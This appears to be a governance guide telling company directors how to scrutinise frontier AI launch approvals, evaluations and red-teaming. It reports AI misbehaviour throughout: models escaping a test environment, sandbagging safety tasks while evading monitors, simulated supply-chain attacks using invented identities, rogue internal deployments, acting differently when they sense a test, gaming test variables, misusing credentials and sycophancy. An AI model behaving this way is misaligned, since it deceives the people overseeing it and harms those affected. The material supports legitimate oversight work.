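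The boards also differ in how much control they have over the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides. In 2024, however, the company said its committee would approve the framework that set the criteria for launches. A director could reasonably ask whether the committee approved version 2 and whether it will approve the revision.

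### Three approvals that did not hold up

Before the current framework, OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed major releases through a joint Deployment Safety Board. In three reported episodes, statements about the safety board's approval turned out to be wrong or incomplete. The fullest account is in *The Optimist* (2025), a book by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, and in an excerpt the newspaper published.

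In the winter of 2022, OpenAI's directors were considering three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, which the company had not yet released. According to Hagey, chief executive Sam Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, asked to see the approvals and found that the safety board had approved only one.

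Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the safety board's approval. Hagey writes that OpenAI's independent directors found out by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and also a director, had mentioned it there. When Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* asked about the tests in 2024, Microsoft at first denied that they had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that its Bing search engine had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and said that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

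The third episode concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Hagey reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the safety board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, included the exchange in the material he gave to the independent directors. They went on to dismiss Altman that November, but he returned within days.

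Altman and OpenAI dispute the general picture. When Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, Altman replied that he strongly disagreed with her recollection of events. Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after Altman's dismissal, pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review found that the old board acted because trust had broken down, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Both men replied before Hagey's book came out, and neither addressed the three episodes one by one.

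The evidence for the Indian test is the strongest, because Microsoft conceded the central fact. The other two accounts rest on documents that Hagey describes and on the memories of people who had fallen out with Altman. Neither shows that he meant to mislead anyone. A chief executive can misremember which of three features a committee approved, or take a lawyer's vague remark as permission. His intent hardly matters to a director, because the board would have been misinformed either way.

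Toner and Murati each exposed a problem with an ordinary check. Toner asked for the document, and Murati asked the lawyer. Nobody made a similar check on India because nobody had told the directors there was anything to check, and a request for approvals would have brought up only the releases that management chose to list. The board would have caught it by asking for a list of every place where people outside the company were already using the model, including tests run by partners, with the approval for each.

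### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Sign-offs also depend on who prepares the reports. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin's summary of the article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the change came at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing.

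An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, *The Next Web*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. *The Next Web* added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing.

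Both sides describe specialists who each lead on one kind of risk. They disagree about whether those specialists still form a team, and outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. Constantin worried that no single team now saw all the risks together, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does. Some risks span more than one specialty. For instance, a model that is good at hacking might disable the monitoring that a biological safeguard relies on, and each specialist could assume the other had covered it.

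A director can avoid the argument about names by asking who wrote each part of the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, and who was responsible for risks that span more than one part. The director can also compare the current organisation chart with the company's policies. As recently as May 2026, OpenAI listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework. If nobody now holds that post, the board should know who took over its duties.

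### How staff dissent reaches directors

OpenAI's directors learned about the test in India because an employee happened to meet one of them in a hallway. Companies have since set up more dependable ways to report concerns, but most are meant for a particular kind of complaint.

Anthropic's staff can report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised procedure, which lets employees make informal inquiries before deciding whether to report.

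OpenAI's employees can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company carries it out. They can also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Someone who worked on one test can then check whether the summary matches what they found. The framework doesn't give such concerns a route to the board. But the company said in 2024 that its committee would have regular contact with safety and security team representatives, and members can use those meetings to ask about the next release.

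California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, adds another channel by requiring large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risk report serious dangers anonymously. The company must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

Quarterly reporting is too slow for a launch. If an engineer objects two weeks before the release, the objection may not appear in the board's papers until the public has been using the model for a month. An engineer may also think a launch unwise without believing that anyone has broken a rule. Directors most need to hear disagreement about whether a test was hard enough, but it doesn't fit easily on a form for reporting violations. The internal feedback on Anthropic's Risk Reports suits such disagreement better, because reviewers criticise the analysis itself and the board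 receives their comments. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report. But the reviewers' comments normally reach the directors only after the executives have approved the report.

Doubts among staff may be common. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. "Many" is imprecise, and the reported fears were about unreleased models in general rather than a specific release candidate. Still, a board that read this report and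 then received a launch paper with no recorded dissent would have good reason to ask how management had looked for dissent.

The simplest way for the committee to find out what the testers think is to meet them without the executives proposing the launch. A director can ask each tester what they would have done with more time, and whether they would sign the recommendation themselves. Some will still be reluctant to speak, particularly when a stock-market listing has made their shares valuable, so the committee should also invite written comments, sent directly to its chair by a deadline before the vote.

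### What a signed approval should record

A launch paper often reduces all of this to a row of ticks under a heading such as "approvals complete", so a director should ask for the approvals themselves. Each one should show a person's name and the date on which that person decided. The name is needed even where a committee made the decision, because a committee can't explain later what it understood at the time. If the date falls after the model reached its first outside users, the person ratified a release that had already begun, as seems to have happened with the test in India.

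The approval should identify the exact version reviewed, including its safeguards and settings. If engineers have changed the model since then, someone has to decide in writing whether the approval still applies. A claim that a review was unnecessary needs the same treatment as an approval. If the GPT-4 Turbo exemption had needed a lawyer's signature, Murati would not have needed to check it.

An approval's conditions can easily get lost between the reviewer and the board. "Approved for verified customers, with monitoring in place" can become "approved" after two rounds of summary. An approval should therefore list its conditions, who must meet them and by when, and what would make it lapse. OpenAI already documents, under its Frontier Governance Framework, why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. Directors can ask for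 that document and attach it to the approval.

The record should include dissent in the dissenter's own words. Suppose four of five reviewers recommend release and the fifth objects because nobody has retested a serious jailbreak on the final version. A summary that reports "broad support" would be accurate but would omit the missing retest, which a director could check before the vote. If nobody objected, the record should name everyone management asked.

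## What the evaluations covered and what they left out

Even a complete set of signatures is only as reliable as the test results the reviewers saw. A launch paper that lists forty evaluations can look thorough even if thirty of them measure the same ability in the same way. Gaps are easier to spot in a grid with risk areas down the side and model configurations across the top.

### Reading coverage as a grid

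Most launches need at least three columns, one for each version of the model tested. Tests of the model without refusals (the "helpful-only" version) indicate what someone could get from it after defeating its safeguards. The model with safeguards is closest to what an ordinary customer will use. An agent with tools can run code, search the web and work through hundreds of steps, so it may succeed at tasks the same model can't do in a chat.

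In a hypothetical example, management tells a board that it has "completed evaluations in all four risk areas" for a new model, and a director asks to see the grid.

| Risk area | Model without refusals | Model with safeguards | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tested | Tested | Empty |
| Cybersecurity | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| AI self-improvement | Empty | Empty | Tested |
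| Harmful manipulation | Empty | Tested | Empty |

Every row has at least one result, so management told the truth. But only seven of the twelve cells are filled, and the five empty ones don't all mean the same thing.

The biology gap is the most worrying. An agent that can run protein-design software may help someone design a pathogen more than a chatbot would, so chat results can't replace agent results. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reports that two versions of Astra were the first models it had tested to generate designable proteins within the limits of its task.

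The two gaps under self-improvement may be harmless. Models seldom refuse ordinary machine-learning work, so removing refusals might change nothing. And when a model reaches High in this area, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires tighter security around the model but no safeguards against misuse. Management should still write down this reasoning and the refusal rate that supports it.

A company may leave the cells for manipulation empty as a matter of policy. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework calls the company's approach to this risk exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may address it better than evaluations before release. This is reasonable for influence operations, which can spread across many accounts. It also means the public will be using the model before anyone has measured the danger, and the board should know it is accepting this.

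Sometimes a cell is empty because the company ran a test and distrusted the result. Anthropic put Claude Haiku 4.5 through scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The company withheld the full results because the model often recognised the scenarios as tests, according to a passage of the system card quoted by Willison (2025). Withholding an unreliable number is sensible, but it leaves the board with no evidence for that cell.

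A company can also fill a cell with a result from another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. By September, Anthropic rated that risk as low rather than very low in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Any later doubts about a borrowed result also apply to the claim it supports, so the cell should name the model that the testers used.

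The grid may also lack a row or column that it needs. During internal testing, OpenAI noticed its agents communicating with other agents that were working for the same user in Codex, its coding product. The company acknowledges that none of the agent-communication measurements in Astra's system card captures how readily they do this. Risks inside the company are also easy to leave out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents there could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. A grid that covers only the product for sale would omit that finding. A director can look for missing rows by asking staff what surprised them most when they used the model, then checking whether the grid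 covers it.

### Whether the testers had the release candidate

Test results are evidence about the release candidate only if the testers had that version. Developers often keep training a model during testing. Early testing is useful because it leaves time to build safeguards, but the results are for the early checkpoint.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested what OpenAI's system card calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. Whether "near-final" is good enough depends on what changed afterwards. If engineers only adjusted the wording of the model's refusals, a test of its chemistry knowledge probably still holds, but if they added another round of reinforcement learning on long coding tasks, someone should repeat the agent tests.

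A helpful-only model differs somewhat from the one on sale, and it isn't always more capable. When OpenAI asked both versions of Astra to predict how mutations would affect a human protein, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only model 0.35. When they had to predict whether bat coronaviruses would enter mammalian cells, the ordinary model scored 0.42 and the helpful-only model 0.45. Using the higher score on each test is the cautious choice.

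Safeguards can even change which model answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, which describes outside evaluations of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a log but not in the answer. The paper reports that the same prompts were refused when sent through the programming interface, and evaluators could count a refusal as a failure or retry the prompt on Opus 4.8. Two honest teams could therefore publish different scores for "Fable 5", one of them based partly on another model's answers.

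Engineers can make it easy for directors to check that the model tested is the release candidate. They can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's files that changes if anyone alters even one number in the model. If every test result includes the hash of the model tested, a director can compare it with the release candidate's. Settings and safeguards need version numbers too, because many of them are outside the model's files.

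### How hard the testers tried

OpenAI's policy sets a demanding standard for elicitation. Testers should remove refusals and use the most capable settings and the best available scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps. Even then, a score is "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A score of 30% means the model can do at least that well, but a busy reader may take it as the most the model can do.

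A test's time limit alone can decide its result. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents, but no expert hints. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some protections found in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Directors should therefore ask which version of the software was attacked, as well as asking about the model.

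Published research often leaves out such details. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that a claim about capability which omits the elicitation method is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger budgets of text to work with and let them resubmit answers, but used only one simple scaffold, so the results are a lower bound on what more computing power can achieve. A director can ask for a plot of the score against the budget. If the score was still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score mostly reflects that budget limit.

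How testers count refusals can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 38 questions. OpenAI then counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes, which raised the score to 90%, or 54 questions. SecureBio instead drops refused questions when it scores its own tests. That method would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

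OpenAI's method is deliberately cautious, but it can make a model appear to have learned something when it has only started refusing more. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary, suggests this may explain the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores, which OpenAI also attributes mostly to safety training. The board should see the raw score, the adjusted score and, where possible, a result from the helpful-only model, which needs much less adjustment.

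### Tests that no longer measure much

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. ExploitBench measures whether models can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Some of that score may have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that. OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

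Saturation matters less in tests of dangerous abilities, because after a high score the company already has to assume that the model has the ability. It matters more in tests of safeguards, such as one that measured whether users can override higher-priority instructions, on which Astra scored 99.99%. That score leaves almost no room to detect further improvement and gives little information about other kinds of attack.

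A score of zero may also be unreliable. On a test of predicting which proteins would bind to a target, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra, generally the stronger model, scored 0%. OpenAI was already retiring the test. Its staff had noticed that some checkpoints could work out how many correct answers each question had, because a variable in the test environment had a name containing "single_true".

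Tests also become less informative when models recognise them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They used 746 transcripts of both kinds and asked each model questions such as whether a conversation was part of an evaluation. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models did better than their predecessors. Because the researchers asked directly, the results don't show how often models notice a test unprompted, or whether they change their behaviour when they do.

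Other evidence suggests that models often notice when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic looked inside a model for signs that it recognised a test. Anthropic found these signs in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. When Apollo tested Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

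It is less clear how much awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much more spoken awareness than in earlier models but only modest effects on behaviour so far. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo, cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, gives direct evidence that awareness can change a safety result. Models in that experiment acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed their reasoning about being tested.

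Running the same test more often doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of test runs and the company's limit is 10%. If misbehaviour is 20 percentage points more common in real use, the true rate is 25%, and no number of extra test runs will reveal it. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that, in general, an average score can't identify the difference between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use.

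OpenAI replayed its staff's past coding tasks with Astra and Sol, and found signs of awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. After it removed the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Awareness therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, although this method catches only suspicions that a model puts into words.

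### What zero failures can prove

As a rule of thumb, if a model never fails in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A model that fails at a rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing every trial. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

A model that shows no failures in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of 1%. Rarer faults are even easier to miss. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 trials (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). The team would need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

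Some of Astra's results come from much larger samples. In a simulated research task, Apollo counted how often the model falsified data labels, with and without a prompt explaining the harm inaccurate data would cause. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI counted actions at severity 3, meaning a reasonable user would strongly object to them, and severity 4, meaning they would form part of a broader misaligned plan.

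| Result | Failures per million that it allows, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 in 300 (invented) | Up to 10,000 |
| 17 false labels in 10,000 runs without the prompt | About 1,100 to 2,700 |
| 0 false labels in 20,000 runs with the prompt | Up to 150 |
| 34 flags at severity 3 or above in 54,218 tasks | About 450 to 880 |
| 0 flags at severity 4 in 54,218 tasks | Up to 55 |

These ranges assume that every trial is independent, which is often wrong. Apollo's 20,000 runs all used one simulated task, so they provide a good deal of evidence about that task but little about others. The Haiku test that Anthropic distrusted consisted of many variants of three scenarios. If a model treats all the variants of a scenario alike, the useful sample size is closer to three than to the number of runs, and three trials without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%. A director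 should ask for the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of runs.

If the grader or monitor catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. A report of no severity-4 actions is therefore weak evidence if the monitor often misses such actions.

### Test prompts and real use

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the model will face, which test prompts almost never are. OpenAI builds some of its safety benchmarks from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Such tests exaggerate how often the model fails with ordinary users. Other tests may understate it because they include only problems their designers thought of.

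Attackers look for prompts that work, so their prompts are even less like a random sample. Suppose one prompt in a thousand gets past a safeguard. A random user would seldom enter such a prompt, but once someone posts one online, the failure rate among people who copy it could be close to 100%. A low average failure rate is therefore more reassuring about accidents than about deliberate misuse.

Replaying real tasks makes a test more like real use, but only for the users who supplied the tasks. OpenAI's 54,218 tasks came from its own employees, and another model simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI therefore treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use. A hospital that lets Astra handle its appointments would give it different work and permissions, and different ways to fail.

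### Why scores need error bars

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions, and a different set would have given a slightly different score. On the 60-question biology test, Astra's raw score of 63% has a 95% range of about 51% to 74%. In another test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 software targets modelled on OpenAI's internal systems, a rate of 45% with a range of about 27% to 65%.

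Wide ranges matter most when a score is near a threshold. Astra solved 78% of the problems in a test based on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which OpenAI reports was below its indicative threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement. The range for that score is about 63% to 88%. If the threshold were 85%, the test could not show with much confidence that the model was below it.

Error bars reflect only random sampling variation, so they don't account for problems such as a wrong checkpoint, a weak scaffold or a leaked answer. In the biology test, the choice of how to count refusals changed Astra's score by 27 points, more than twice the margin of error on the raw score.

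### Thresholds and "we could not rule it out"

A company should set each danger threshold before anyone sees a score. If staff choose between 50% and 60% after learning that a model scored 55%, they will already know that choosing 50% would delay the launch.

Astra's biology tests show how hard this can be. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four evaluations, three of them new, and called the pass marks preliminary. A survey of 14 outside experts informed the marks for the new tests. Astra fell short of all four marks. It also fell short on the two older tests that OpenAI was retiring, and the company says it began work on their replacements before it started testing Astra. OpenAI therefore seems unlikely to have changed the tests to get a lower rating. A director could check by comparing when staff set each mark with when the first score came in.

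Developers can still use judgement once the results are in. Astra passed the High thresholds on three of four biology tests and missed the fourth, with an adjusted 45% against a threshold of 54%. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway. It also suspected that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was inflated, but still rated the model Critical for cybersecurity on the wider evidence. Being stricter than the scores require needs little justification, but if management wants to be more lenient, for example by dismissing a high score as memorisation, the board should see written reasons and the name of the person who accepted them.

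On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. A company that cannot rule out a capability should act as if the model had crossed the threshold until better evidence shows otherwise. OpenAI's governance framework reports that the company has done this before, "out of an abundance of caution", even without direct evidence. That passage describes past practice, and a board may prefer to make it a rule.

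OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, and expanded testing of the safeguards. By September 1, after more evaluations, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have run a Critical model under weaker controls for 25 days.

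"We found no evidence that the model crosses the threshold" could be true after one afternoon of testing, so it is a much weaker statement than that the model does not cross it. A director who reads it should ask whether management can rule out a crossing and, if not, which safeguards now apply.

### Coverage questions for management

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which cells are empty, and why? | A reason for each, the person who accepted the gap, and a date for any test still to come |
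| Which version did each test use? | A fingerprint that matches the release candidate, or a list of later changes and the tests that staff repeated because of them |
| How hard did the testers try? | The tools, attempts, hours and computing budget, with raw and refusal-adjusted scores |
| Does the test still work? | Earlier models' scores on the same version, checks for leaked answers, and results with and without signs of awareness |
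| What failure rate do the results still allow? | The number of distinct scenarios, the 95% upper bound, and the failures that this would mean at the expected level of use |
| When did staff set the threshold? | A date before the first score, and written reasons for any later change |
| Can you rule out the next threshold? | The evidence for a yes, or the safeguards that follow from a no |

In the cell for cybersecurity and agents with tools, a good entry might record that the release candidate solved 12 of 40 tasks, or 30%, with a 95% range of 18% to 45%. It would also record that each attempt could last up to 48 hours, that the score levelled off after 30 hours, and that staff had set the threshold at 50% six weeks before the test. If the range had reached 50%, the team would have needed to run more tasks before telling the board that the model was below the threshold.

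## What red teams and outside testers found

A company can fill every cell of a coverage grid and still miss a failure that nobody thought to test for. Red-teamers search for such failures. In an evaluation, staff give every model the same tasks so they can compare one release with the next. A red-teamer chooses each new test based on the model's last answer, and two red-teamers working on the same model may find entirely different problems. The resulting list shows ways the model can fail, but its length is a poor guide to how often customers will have problems.

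Good findings often become evaluations. OpenAI's honeypot test, for example, grew out of the attack on Hugging Face. But such a test checks for a problem the company already knows about, so someone still has to look for new ones.

### Why hours and headcounts say little

If a launch paper says that 250 experts spent 4,000 hours red-teaming the model, a director learns how much effort the company made, but not whether the experts knew the subject, which version they attacked, whether its safeguards were on, or whether anyone fixed what they found. Automated red-teaming can produce far larger numbers, because one AI model can attack another all night, but those numbers are informative only if the attacking model performs as well as it can. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported that Astra had underperformed on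 safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it.

A board learns more from when testers found the serious problems. If they found 12 new ones in the first week, then 9, 11 and 10 in the next three, they were still finding them at almost the same rate when time ran out, and more probably remain. Weekly counts of 12, 5, 2 and 0 are more reassuring, though the testers may only have run out of ideas.

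A second team, working independently, can help estimate how many problems remain undiscovered. If the first team found 20 problems and the second found 15, with 10 on both lists, the second team caught half of the first team's problems. It probably caught about half of all the problems too, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five would remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy problems.

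### How much effort a break takes

The hours a red team spent testing a model are informative when reported with the results. The relevant measure is how often attackers get past a safeguard for a given amount of time, money, skill or number of attempts. Safes are rated in a similar way. A TL-30 rating means that a safe resisted thirty minutes of attack by testers with specified tools, so a buyer learns much more from it than from hearing that some experts tried to open the safe.

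For one set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI gives attackers a set number of attempts and lets them adapt to the model's answers. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt, so allowing more attempts can lower its score but never raise it. Results for prompt injections show how much this way of counting matters. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, to make it do something its user never asked for. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these, which suggests that an attacker succeeds about once in 500 tries. The security company Gray Swan used a different set of attacks and counted whether any of 15 attempts succeeded. By that measure, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra with safeguards on, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

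Even the 8.5% is an average, so every scenario could have a small chance of failing, or a few could fail nearly every time while the rest pass. The second case is worse for a customer who works in one of the weak areas but easier to fix, so a director should ask for the results from the worst scenarios as well as the average.

A good entry in a launch paper might say that two specialists who knew how the safeguards worked got usable answers to 3 of 20 forbidden questions, in a median time of 60 hours, compared with 8 hours for the previous model. It should also say whether the testers faced the account bans that a real attacker would. Only the first attacker has to spend this long, since anyone can copy a published method. The board therefore also needs to know how quickly the company can notice and block a new method.

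### The findings record

The most useful red-teaming document is a findings record, with one row for every problem a tester reported, including those engineers have fixed. These rows come from an invented record for a model due for release in June.

| Finding | Severity | Version tested | Fix | Retest on the release candidate | If open, who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives restricted chemistry help late in long conversations | High | Checkpoint of April 3 | More refusal training | 0 failures in 200 attempts, half of them new variants | Closed |
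| Agent uses passwords it comes across without asking | High | Checkpoint of April 17 | New standing instruction | 6 failures in 200, down from 41 | Head of safety, May 20, for 30 days |
| Monitor misses misconduct in languages other than English | Medium | Checkpoint of April 3 | Retrained monitor | None | Nobody |
| Seems too eager to agree with upset users | None given | Release candidate | None | None | Nobody |

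Of the first three findings, all of which management could call "addressed", only the first has a fix that has passed testing, and by the 3/*n* rule even that result allows a failure rate of up to 1.5%. The second is much rarer now but still open, and a named person has accepted it for a limited time. The third has a fix that may or may not work.

Severity ratings should follow a scale the company set before testing began. If someone changes a rating, the record should keep the old rating and the reason for the change. The engineer who built a fix shouldn't write the new variants for its retest, because that engineer will tend to think of cases the fix already handles.

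The finding in the last row is the easiest to overlook because it has no score, it doesn't involve a specific broken rule, and the tester can't say exactly what is wrong. OpenAI went ahead with a launch in April 2025 despite a similar warning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, is a frank account of how this happened.

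The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs-up from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, as they do with each new model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't call it sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

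OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch evaluations measured it. Its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process. The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call."

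OpenAI watched early use for two days and by Sunday saw clearly that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test with users could hardly have caught this fault, because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on those ratings. The model had learned to please people, which caused both the fault and the good test result. The vibe checks were the only evidence that didn't depend on users being pleased.

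The safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while tests for deception and hallucination mainly tracked progress. The company said it would now treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to try some updates early with volunteers who would give direct feedback. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

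Experienced testers probably feel uneasy about many models that turn out fine, and OpenAI's account covers only the time they were right. A company that stopped for every hunch would release very little. But OpenAI could have spent a few days checking the testers' concerns before deciding whether to launch. It could have asked them for the conversations that bothered them, run the old and new versions on fifty more like them, and had other staff compare the answers without knowing which version wrote which.

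A director can ask to read the testers' comments in their own words, especially those with no severity rating, even without being able to judge whether a model feels off. The director can then ask how anyone checked whether each comment was right. "The metrics looked good" isn't an adequate answer if the tester described something that no metric covered.

### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on September 3, 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". On September 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. AISI reported that Astra carried out these attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

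OpenAI's claim rests on several tests. In the largest, the replay of its staff's past coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. However, the replay produced more flags for Astra than for Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. Another test looked at what the models did after a second AI model blocked an action as unsafe. Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI also gave the models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments or leaked data, fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra. With the default confirmation rules for users' agents, they fell from 8.0% to 3.0%.

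AISI ran a much narrower test. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of very hard cybersecurity challenges in which previous attempts had failed and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the computers and outside developers, so Astra never touched a real system. The researchers generated 100 scenarios and ran each five times, for up to 200 turns. They switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt by itself.

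Astra sometimes chose an outside software project, wrote malicious code for it, and invented identities to persuade the project's developers to accept the code. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the exact rates.

| | OpenAI's replay | AISI's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Past coding work by OpenAI staff | Very hard cyber challenges after repeated failure |
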